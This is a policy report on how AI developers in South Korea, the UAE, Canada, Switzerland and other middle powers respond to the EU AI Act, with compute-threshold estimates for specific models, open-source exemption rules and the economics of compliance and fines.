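# How AI developers outside the United States, China and the European Union respond to foreign safety rules

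## The developers, the foreign rules and the possible responses

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. American and Chinese companies build the strongest models, but companies and public institutes in South Korea, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, India, Canada, Singapore, Israel and Switzerland also build them. A model released in Seoul or Abu Dhabi can have users in Berlin within hours, which can bring its developer under European law.

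The main foreign law for these developers is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. Part of it binds developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, even when the developer is based outside the EU. California has a law on the very largest models, and South Korea's AI Basic Act is foreign law for developers outside South Korea. The AI Act covers much smaller models than the Californian law does, so most of these developers are likely to encounter it first.

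Writers on AI policy use the term "middle power" for a country other than the United States or China that has real AI capacity or influence. France and Germany fit that description, but the AI Act is domestic law for the French developer Mistral, so the question of how developers respond to foreign safety rules arises for middle powers outside the EU. Many of those countries' governments want "sovereign AI", which the Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) explains as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests.

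### Who the developers are

South Korea has the largest group of these developers. LG AI Research, the research arm of the LG conglomerate, makes the EXAONE models. SK Telecom, a mobile operator, makes A.X, and the start-up Upstage makes Solar. Motif Technologies is a younger start-up, and Naver, the country's main search company, makes HyperCLOVA X. All five have competed in a state-backed contest to build a national model. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government dropped Naver's team in January 2026 and Motif's in August. Motif had the best benchmark result of the four remaining teams, but the evaluators gave more weight to practical use.

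The other countries have one or two well-known developers each. Sakana AI is a Tokyo start-up founded by former Google researchers. In Abu Dhabi, the government's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models, and the technology group G42 has backed models for Arabic. Sarvam, in Bengaluru, concentrates on Indian languages. AI Singapore, a national research programme, concentrates on Southeast Asian languages and often further trains other developers' models. Israel's AI21 Labs and Canada's Cohere both sell to businesses. Cohere's customers can run its models privately and keep sensitive data in-house. Cohere recently struck a deal with the German developer Aleph Alpha, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The Swiss model Apertus comes from two universities and the national supercomputing centre.

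These organisations have very different things at stake in Europe. A university consortium loses no revenue if Germans stop using its model. Cohere might.

### How far they stand from the leaders

A frontier developer is one whose newest models are among the few most capable in the world. At the end of 2026, no middle-power developer outside the EU meets that standard, though some are closer than others.

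The easiest way to compare the models is the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from a common set of tests. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, with a score of 63. Its comparison page *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a score of 60. The Korean scores in the table come from Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026), which noted that Motif's and Upstage's scores were the highest for any model from outside the United States and China.

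| Model | Developer | Country | Index score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | United States | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 60 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | South Korea | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | South Korea | 42 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | South Korea | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | South Korea | 31 |

Motif 3 thus reached about three quarters of the leader's score and LG's model about half. The Korean contest's original target was roughly 95 percent of the leading models' performance, or about 60 points on this index. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reported in October that officials now concede the target has become harder to reach. They plan a separate programme for frontier models.

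The gap has probably grown since August. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a harder set of tests in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and no model with downloadable weights scored above 32. The new scores are not comparable with the August ones, but the gap between the leader and the best model in the open-weight class, which includes the leading Korean models, widened from 3 points to 12 when the tests changed. Raschka (2026) lists the European model Mistral Large 4 at 26 on the new version.

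Scores are lower outside Korea. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the index from the end of May, lists Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model at 18 and TII's Falcon-H1R-7B at 16, when the leader scored 61. The Falcon model is tiny by current standards, so its score is weak evidence of what TII could build with more computing power.

Raschka points out that the current version of the index consists mainly of English text tasks, which could put developers who build for their own languages at a disadvantage. But when a team at Seoul National University used 9,396 questions to test Korean and foreign models on their Korean, foreign models still took the top score in all seven areas, as 서 (2026) reported in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*. The margin ranged from under 4 percentage points in basic science to almost 24 in common sense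 and context. The Korean entrants were older models such as EXAONE 4.0, so Motif 3 and its contemporaries might do better.

The AI Act bases its heaviest safety duties on the computing power used to train a model, so even a country's leading developer can fall below the threshold for them.

### The Brussels effect

The best-known explanation of why a company in Seoul would follow a rule from Brussels comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU can spread its regulations around the world without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

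In the effect's de facto form, companies adapt to EU rules in order to sell in Europe, then apply the same rules everywhere because one standard costs less than several. In its de jure form, foreign governments copy EU rules into their own law. Bradford (2021) explains in *The European Union in a globalised world* that the first can lead to the second, because a company that already bears the cost of EU rules has a reason to lobby for the same rules at home.

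Bradford sets five conditions that must all hold for a jurisdiction to have this power. It needs a consumer market too large for companies to skip. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and authority to make working rules for that market. It needs the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must also target something that cannot move to a laxer country, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, it must be costly for companies to make different versions of the product for different markets, a property Bradford calls non-divisibility.

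Non-divisibility is the most important condition in the theory because it separates the companies that adopt one standard worldwide from those that keep a European version and a cheaper one for everybody else. The obstacle to splitting may be legal, since two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. It may be technical, as when engineers cannot separate a service by country. Or it may be economic, when two versions are possible but the loss of scale makes them too expensive. Bradford adds that some companies could split their products but choose not to, to protect their reputation.

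Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes the voluntary spread of EU rules through companies from extraterritorial law, where an EU statute itself applies to a company elsewhere. The distinction matters a good deal for judging a developer, but people often blur it by using "Brussels effect" for any influence of EU law abroad. If a Korean company writes technical documentation for its German customers because the AI Act requires it, the company is obeying a law that applies to it. Bradford's de facto effect begins when the company gives the same documentation to customers in Jakarta, where no law requires it.

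Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought that the theory would carry over to AI for parts of the AI Act. Their argument depends on what they call early forking. If a rule affects a choice that developers make early, such as a fundamental design feature, a company that wants both a compliant and a non-compliant version has to develop the two in parallel. It may be cheaper to sell the compliant version everywhere. They also expected developers of general-purpose models to build in some EU requirements, so that products made from those models would comply by default. But they wrote before ChatGPT and before the final text of the Act, and they thought the effect most likely for large American companies with plenty of European business.

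Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, is more doubtful. The GDPR dealt with a familiar problem, privacy, whereas the risks of AI are much less certain, and Crum expects regulators to borrow selectively from one another while they learn what works. Crum also doubts that a few giants will dominate AI as they dominate the internet economy, and adds that AI companies may welcome regulation because customers trust a product more when a public authority vouches for it. Such a company would adopt some safety measures even if nobody forced it, which makes it harder to infer motives from behaviour.

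### What changes when anyone can download the model

Bradford's theory fits products that a company sells, but many middle-power developers also give models away. SemiAnalysis reports that all four Korean teams in the national contest released their newest models openly in July 2026. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, which weakens several of the five conditions.

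Market size gives developers less reason to comply when a model is free to download, because the download brings in no money by itself, though developers often use free models to advertise paid services. The condition about the immovable target also weakens. European users stay in Europe, but they can get the model even if the developer has no office, bank account or paying customer there. The rules remain as strict as before, but regulatory capacity is reduced because officials have little to seize or fine in their own territory.

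Non-divisibility is hard to assess because it depends on what the developer would have to split. Training a second version of the model on different data for Europe could mean paying for much of the training twice. Splitting access costs almost nothing, because one sentence in the licence can exclude European users. That sentence is hard to enforce once the weights are released, since copies circulate beyond the developer's control. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can enforce the exclusion more easily by refusing connections or payments from a given country.

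### Four responses, often from the same developer

A developer that faces a foreign rule has four broad options.

- Compliance: it offers the model in the regulated market and does what the rule requires, either for that market alone or worldwide.
- Exit: it stops offering the model in that market, or cancels a launch there.
- Geo-fencing: it bars users in the territory, by technical blocking or through the terms of the licence.
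- Open-weight release: it publishes the weights and lets other people carry the model into the market.

Exiting a country differs from geo-fencing it. A company that exits gives up its business there, but people in the country may still be able to reach its website, which a geo-fence would block. A developer that releases open-weight models can still comply fully with the rules, and open-weight release does not by itself exempt it from the AI Act, which also covers models offered free of charge.

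A developer can respond in several ways at once because it usually has several products. Imagine a Korean company that limits its chat service to users with a Korean phone number, publishes the weights of a smaller model for everyone, and sells its best model to a German carmaker with all the documentation that EU law requires. It would be misleading to say that the company as a whole complies with the AI Act or avoids it, so a sound judgement has to concern one product in one market.

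### Three questions for judging a case

A developer's response for each product can be classified mainly by whether the model is available in the regulated market, whether the developer does what the rule requires, and whether it would have done so without the rule.

The question of what a developer would have done without the rule is the easiest to skip, and the answer can reverse the conclusion. Take an invented Canadian company, Tamarack, that sells a model in Germany and publishes a report on its safety tests with every release, in Canada as well as in Europe. A new EU rule requires such reports, but Tamarack published its first one two years before anyone proposed the rule, because Canadian banks would not buy the model without one. The rule therefore changed nothing, even though Tamarack complies with it and does the same at home, as the Brussels effect would predict. If Tamarack had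 started publishing in the month the rule took effect, with no such pressure from customers, the same reports would be good evidence for Bradford's theory.

A developer's absence from Europe is a response to the AI Act only if the Act influenced its decision. A developer with no product there may have studied the Act and decided to stay away, or it may have built a model for Korean call centres and never considered Europe.

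Nobody can observe what a company would have done under different law, so the evidence has to be indirect. Dates help, as in Tamarack's case, and so do comparisons with similar developers not subject to the rule, or with the same developer's conduct in countries that have no such rule. The company's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a firm that is late with a product may blame a regulator for its own delay.

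## Whether the EU's rules apply to a given model

Whether the AI Act applies to a developer's model, and what it requires, depends on how much computing power was used to train the model, how the model reached Europe, who put it there and what the licence permits. Anyone judging the developer's response to the Act needs to know both.

The Act is vague on several of these points. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, explain how the Commission interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the guidelines do not bind developers. But the Commission enforces the rules according to its own interpretation, so a developer that interprets them differently may have to defend its view in court.

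### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This definition has no numerical threshold, so the Commission added a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns.

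This threshold is low for a language model in 2026, and nearly every well-known model meets it.

The compute threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, because it does one narrow job. A model below the threshold can still qualify as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. These exceptions could matter to a company in Bengaluru that makes speech recognition for Indian languages, but they will not help the maker of a chatbot.

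### How a model reaches the EU market

The duties begin when a developer places the model on the EU market, which means first making it available there, for payment or free of charge, in the course of a commercial activity.

The Commission lists many ways to place a model on the EU market. A developer can offer the model through a cloud service, a phone app, a web chatbot or an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. It can also copy the model onto a customer's own machines or upload it to a public repository for direct download. A model that customers never use directly can also count if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it provides to others.

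Most of the developers in this report come under the EU's rules by uploading their models to a repository. LG AI Research published K-EXAONE 2.0 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 31 July 2026, and SK Telecom offers A.X K2 there too. The Commission considers the developer that uploads a model to be its provider, not the site that hosts it, so a single upload from Seoul can create duties for the developer under European law.

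One way a developer could contest this is to argue that its offer was never aimed at Europe. The Commission wants its examples read alongside the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law. Under that guide, an online offer counts when the seller targets buyers in the EU, and the languages on offer are one sign of that. LG would struggle to make this argument because the ten languages K-EXAONE 2.0 supports include German, French, Italian, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese.

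A university could instead argue that it is not engaged in commercial activity. The guidelines contain no test for commercial activity, but a footnote may support this argument. According to the footnote, the Commission raised its compute threshold after the public consultation because some of its sample models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it thought such models did not represent what the Act should cover. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus are the obvious candidates to make this argument, though it would be weaker if they also encouraged businesses to build on the model.

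### Who is responsible when the model is inside another product

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name. For a consortium like the one behind Apertus, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it may treat the consortium itself as the provider instead.

It is more complicated to determine whether the rules apply when a model is built into another company's product. Suppose a developer in Seoul licenses its model to a Korean appliance maker, which uses it for a voice assistant in refrigerators sold in Poland. Even if the developer has never dealt with anyone in Europe, the European Commission would consider the model to be on the EU market from the day the refrigerators go on sale there, and the developer to be its provider.

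The developer can avoid being the provider only if it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion has to cover products meant for the EU as well as the model on its own. If it has done so, the appliance maker becomes the provider and takes on the duties. If the developer had supplied the model to a customer inside the EU, the developer would simply be the provider.

If a contract doesn't mention Europe, the developer keeps the duties under the EU's rules. Even a developer with no plans for Europe therefore has a reason to exclude the EU from its licence, so such a clause is weak evidence that the developer objects to the rules. Responsibility can also shift to a company that retrains another developer's model heavily enough to become the provider of the retrained model.

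### What an open-source licence removes

Providers of general-purpose models have a standard set of duties, and those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, as long as the model is below the threshold for the safety duties.

| Duty | Ordinary licence | Free and open-source licence |
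|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request | Yes | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No |
| Authorised representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

The Commission keeps the last two requirements because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data. The copyright policy must include a way to identify works that rights holders have reserved from data mining and to respect those reservations.

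A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, so publishing the weights is not enough. The Commission says a licence is disqualified if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, caps the number of users, or requires a separate licence for particular commercial uses. Cohere let anyone download the weights of Command A, its 2025 model, but barred commercial use, so Command A does not qualify. TII's Falcon 180B probably does not qualify either, because companies need separate permission to sell hosted access to it.

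The developer also must not charge for the model, and the Commission defines charging broadly. A developer counts as charging if it offers the model only through its own website and shows users paid advertisements, or if it collects personal data as a condition of access and uses the data for anything other than security. It may sell optional support. Finally, the developer must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture, capabilities, limitations and use.

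LG moved K-EXAONE 2.0 to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and said that this allowed unrestricted commercial use. The model card, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, describes the architecture in detail, explains how to run the model and lists its limitations. It also forbids malicious uses that would violate LG's ethical principles, a restriction that Apache 2.0 does not contain. The Commission accepts safety-related restrictions if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups, so this one probably does not disqualify the model from the AI Act's open-source exemption. If the model is below the safety threshold, LG seems to qualify for the exemption, and it needs neither a European representative nor a documentation file for the model. LG said it changed the licence to promote openness and adoption, and the timing alone does not show that the Act played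 a part.

### The safety duties above 10^25 FLOP

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The open-source exemption no longer applies, so the provider must also supply the documentation and appoint a representative.

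The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can be due before training begins.

Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that the Act's safety duties apply. The duties are meant for models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and a developer can try to show, for example with benchmark results, that its model falls short of that. The developer carries the burden of proof and must comply while the Commission considers the case. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of complying with the safety duties.

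This gives developers well behind the leaders a real opportunity. SK Telecom's A.X K2 got little more than half the leader's score on the August Intelligence Index. If the company used 2×10^25 FLOP to train a successor and the gap stayed as wide, it would have a reasonable case that the successor was not among the most advanced models. That case would weaken as the company got closer to its goal of catching up.

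The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. No middle-power model today looks likely to be designated for its capabilities. Designation for impact is harder to rule out, because the criteria include how many people and businesses use the model in the EU.

### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

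That extension may also cover new versions of older models. The European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from its main pre-training run, the long first phase when the model learns from a large body of text, and includes whatever the same developer does to the model afterwards. It also applies the 2027 deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". On a natural reading, a version released in 2026 can have until August 2027 if it descends from a model that was on the EU market before August 2025.

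The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its main changes concern AI systems (finished applications) more than the models underneath. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibitions, more room to process personal data when checking for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. None of these changes affects the two compute thresholds, the open-source exemption or the dates for model providers, so the test still appears to be the one the Commission described in 2025.

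CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office* explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same provider made both the system and the general-purpose model in it. A Korean company that sells Germans a chatbot based on its own model would answer to the AI Office for both.

### How to estimate training compute

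Developers seldom state a FLOP figure, but outsiders can often work one out. For a conventional language model the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter.

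Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 70×10^9 × 15×10^12, or 6.3×10^24 FLOP. That is 63 times the threshold for a general-purpose model and a little under two thirds of the threshold for systemic risk.

The formula needs adjusting for most of the new Korean models because they use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into sections called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, but only 33 billion are active for any one token, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). It was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.7×10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 3.5×10^25 with all of them.

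Whether SK Telecom has safety duties depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. The Commission offers its formula, which uses "total" parameters, only for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Applied to A.X K2, it would make the model a systemic-risk one. The Commission's general method counts the operations that the hardware performs, and idle experts add none. LG also counts only active parameters. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives 23 billion active parameters, 11 trillion tokens and 1.52×10^24 FLOP, which is what the formula produces with active parameters.

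The Commission also lets developers estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. SK Telecom planned to run 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. A B200 can perform at most about 2.25×10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, which limits the whole cluster to about 7×10^24 FLOP. Faster 8-bit arithmetic would double that to 1.4×10^25, so the cluster could not have reached the figure of 3.5×10^25. The figure of 1.7×10^24 is plausible, since it would mean that the chips ran at about 24 percent of their 16-bit peak.

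### Which models fall in which tier

The table applies the formula to models from five countries. It includes three of the six models that Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi, released in November 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the training of all six in unusual detail. The token counts for the three in the table include mid-training, a shorter phase on more carefully chosen data.

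| Model | Country | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 | General-purpose |
| K2-Horizon 32B | UAE | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6×10^24 | General-purpose |
| Falcon 180B | UAE | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8×10^24 | General-purpose |
| K2-Horizon 375B | UAE | 24 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4×10^24 | General-purpose |
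| A.X K1 | South Korea | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0×10^24 | General-purpose |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7×10^24 | General-purpose |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5×10^24 | General-purpose |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | UAE | 0.9 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3.0×10^22 | Below both thresholds |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | 37 billion | Not in the model card | Above 10^25 only after 38 trillion more tokens | General-purpose; systemic risk unlikely |
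| Sarvam 105B | India | At most 105 billion | No figure used | Above 10^25 only after at least 16 trillion tokens | Probably general-purpose only |
| Command A | Canada | 111 billion | No figure used | Above 10^25 after 15 trillion tokens | General-purpose; systemic risk uncertain |

None of the models with enough data to estimate training compute reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so the safety duties do not apply to their developers. The developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model's licence does not qualify as open-source, its developer must also prepare technical documentation, give information to downstream providers and appoint an EU representative. SK Telecom would not break the AI Act's rules for model providers by having no plan for catastrophic misuse of A.X K2. LG reports safety scores for K-EXAONE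 2.0, but those rules did not require the tests if the model is below the threshold and qualifies for the open-source exemption. South Korea's own compute threshold for safety duties is higher than the EU's.

A model's advertised size does not reliably predict its position in the table. K2-Horizon 375B is more than ten times as large as K2-Horizon 32B, yet the smaller model took almost twice as much compute to train, because all its parameters are active and it was trained on more data. A.X K2 took less compute than its smaller predecessor, A.X K1, because SK Telecom trained it on fewer tokens.

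SK Telecom is also closer to the safety threshold than it looks. To reach it, the company would need about six times the compute it used for A.X K2. At the same efficiency, about 3,000 B200 chips could supply that in the same 70 days, which is a modest cluster by the standards of the leading American companies.

### What the simple formula leaves out

For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission wants developers to count nearly all the compute that made the model more capable. This includes the compute used for fine-tuning and other training after the main run, for producing any weights the developer merged or reused, and for generating synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote for training. Developers must count the synthetic text they discarded as well as the text they kept. They can leave out the compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and generating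 publicly accessible synthetic data. Their estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent.

These additions probably change little for the Korean models. LG's figure for K-EXAONE covers only pre-training, but everything else would have to use more than five times as much compute as pre-training to take the model over the 10^25 threshold. For A.X K2, the largest unknown is synthetic data. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. If a model as large as A.X K2 had generated the data, SK Telecom would have needed roughly 126 trillion tokens of it to reach 10^25. Its whole pool of candidate data, including web pages, was 16.2 trillion tokens.

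Synthetic data could have mattered more for K2-Horizon, whose developers generated about 10 trillion tokens of it. But they published their pre-training data, so the Commission does not require them to count the compute used to generate it. A developer that kept the same data private would have to count that compute.

Among the models with complete inputs, Apertus is closest to the compute threshold. Even if the estimate were 30 percent too low, the total would still be below it, at 8.2×10^24, but further large-scale training could bring the model up to the threshold.

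When a developer distils a parent model's abilities into its own model, the Commission also excludes the compute used to train the parent. SK Telecom used stronger open-source models to generate some of its new training data. If this counts as distillation, SK Telecom can benefit from other companies' compute without adding it to its own total. That makes compute a less reliable sign of capability for developers trying to catch up than for the leading companies.

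### Models with missing inputs

K-EXAONE 2.0 is very probably below the threshold, although the figures for it are incomplete. LG built it by enlarging the original K-EXAONE and continuing training, a method that Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) call upcycling in *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report*. The 1.52×10^24 FLOP used to train the first model therefore counts towards the second, which leaves about 8.5×10^24 before the threshold. Because the model has 37 billion active parameters, LG would have needed to train it on another 38 trillion tokens to use that much compute, about three and a half times as many as it used to pre-train the original. LG may have used a lot of compute on synthetic data or later training, but very probably not enough to reach the threshold.

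The parameter count is enough for a rough answer on Sarvam's model too. If all 105 billion parameters were active, the model would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. If only a tenth were active, it would need about 160 trillion, far more than any model in the table was trained on.

Command A is the hard case because Cohere's duties depend on how many tokens it used to train the model. With 111 billion parameters, all active because the model is dense, Command A would cross the compute threshold for the EU's safety duties at about 15 trillion tokens, the amount that the Swiss team used for Apertus. Cohere would owe documentation and copyright duties if it used 10 trillion tokens and the full set of safety duties if it used 20 trillion, and both figures are ordinary for a model of that period. In either case, Cohere would have until August 2027 to comply if the model,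 released in March 2025, was on the EU market before August 2025.

Cohere knows whether its models are above or below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Office can ask. The Act requires developers to include training compute in their technical documentation, but they prepare it for regulators, so customers and researchers do not normally see it. Developers of models under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare this documentation if the model is below 10^25 FLOP, so they are not required to record the figure that determines whether the exemption applies.

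## What the EU market is worth, what compliance costs and who gets investigated

A developer that comes under the AI Act can leave Europe, stay and comply, or stay and ignore the rules. On purely commercial grounds, complying is better than leaving if

P > C

and better than ignoring the rules if

C < q × F

P is the developer's yearly profit from the EU, C is the yearly cost of compliance, q is the chance of a fine in a given year and F is the size of that fine.

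A hypothetical developer has a turnover of €100 million, earns 5 percent of it in the EU and keeps a fifth of that as profit. Its EU profit is €1 million a year, so it should stay in the EU market if compliance costs €300,000. Whether it should comply depends on the size and likelihood of the fine. A 2 percent chance of a €15 million fine, the most the Act allows for a company of this size, is enough to justify compliance, but if the fine is €1 million, the chance has to be 30 percent.

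These sums leave out other reasons to comply, including that the Commission can take a model off the market and that some managers obey the law because it is the law.

### What Europe is worth to a developer

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more. A single developer can make a much larger or smaller share of its sales there. Sarvam, for example, probably depends much less on European customers than Cohere does.

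The EU market is worth to an AI developer the income there that depends on its model. LG, for example, could withdraw its EXAONE model from Europe and keep selling televisions and washing machines there, unless those products contain EXAONE. A parent company's European sales are therefore a poor guide to what its AI laboratory would lose. Without figures for the model's own European revenue, an outsider can only rank these developers roughly, by what they sell and to whom.

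### When a company would follow EU rules everywhere

A company that stays in Europe must also decide whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere. In Siegmann and Anderljung's model, it sells one version worldwide if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − D

R₁ is what the compliant version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the part of the compliance cost that grows with sales there. R₂ and V₂ are the same amounts for a version that ignores EU rules. D is the extra fixed cost of maintaining that second version. The fixed cost of complying with EU rules appears on neither side because the company has already paid it to keep selling in the EU.

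This favours a single version when compliance is mostly paperwork, which costs almost nothing to reuse. It also favours a single version when the rules affect training, because D then includes the cost of training a second model.

Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that some developers of foundation models (the older term for general-purpose models) would probably apply EU standards outside Europe. They said this would depend on whether the final Act covered these models, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance required changes as early as pre-training.

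The Act covers these models, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, these rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 when the system is part of a regulated product. Until then, companies that build such systems have less legal reason to demand evidence from model developers.

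The documentation duties require no changes early in development, but the copyright duty can affect which web pages a developer collects for pre-training. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) based a similar forecast for American companies on such early requirements. It predicted that most would stay in Europe and comply worldwide, though some smaller ones might leave.

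The best available count of compliance covers the training-content summary, which every provider must publish. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries in early August and reported the results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. It graded most of the summaries C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many developers, including large American ones, were therefore doing the minimum or less even in Europe.

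The count is a weak test of the forecast, though. A summary on a public website can be read in every country, so publishing one does not show that the developer chose a worldwide standard. A better test would be whether developers also carry out a duty outside Europe that they could easily drop there, such as giving technical information to the companies that build on their models.

### What compliance costs

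Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a law firm's checklist for model providers, lists the documents to have ready and recommends a procedure for answering the AI Office's questions, but doesn't estimate what either would cost. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 percent, and that verification would cost up to €7,500 more. These figures are only a loose guide to model providers' costs, because the proposal at that time had no duties for general-purpose models.

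By a rough calculation, preparing the copyright policy and training-content summary for SK Telecom's A.X K2 would cost about 6 percent of the computing bill for its main training run. SK Telecom planned to train the model on 512 chips for about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours, which would cost €2.6 million at an assumed €3 per chip-hour. If a lawyer and an engineer each spent six months on the two documents, and each cost the company €150,000 a year, the work would cost €150,000. The extra duties for a model without an open-source licence would add to this.

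This cost hardly changes with the size of the company, so it is a much heavier burden for a start-up than for a mobile operator. It is lower for a developer that recorded its data sources as it collected them, because it can write the summary quickly. A developer that ignored website owners' copyright reservations might have to retrain its model, since documentation can't fix that problem.

The safety duties for models above 10^25 FLOP are likely to cost far more, because they continue for as long as the model is on the market. The Center for AI Policy thought compulsory evaluations might also delay launches in Europe, but considered this a weak reason to make a separate European version.

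### The largest possible fine

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The location of the company's headquarters makes no difference (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

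| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Largest possible fine | Largest fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million | 150% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The ceiling on fines is therefore harshest for small companies, but the Act requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate and to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A start-up is therefore unlikely to be fined more than its turnover. For a laboratory inside a conglomerate, the concern is whether the Commission would count the laboratory's turnover or the whole group's.

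Article 99 of the Act, which covers AI systems, caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, contained no such rule when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Under that text, a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks a fine of at most €300,000 if its chatbot breaks the transparency rules, but up to €15 million if the underlying model breaks the rules for models. The Act's preamble does say that small model developers should have simplified ways to comply, without excessive cost.

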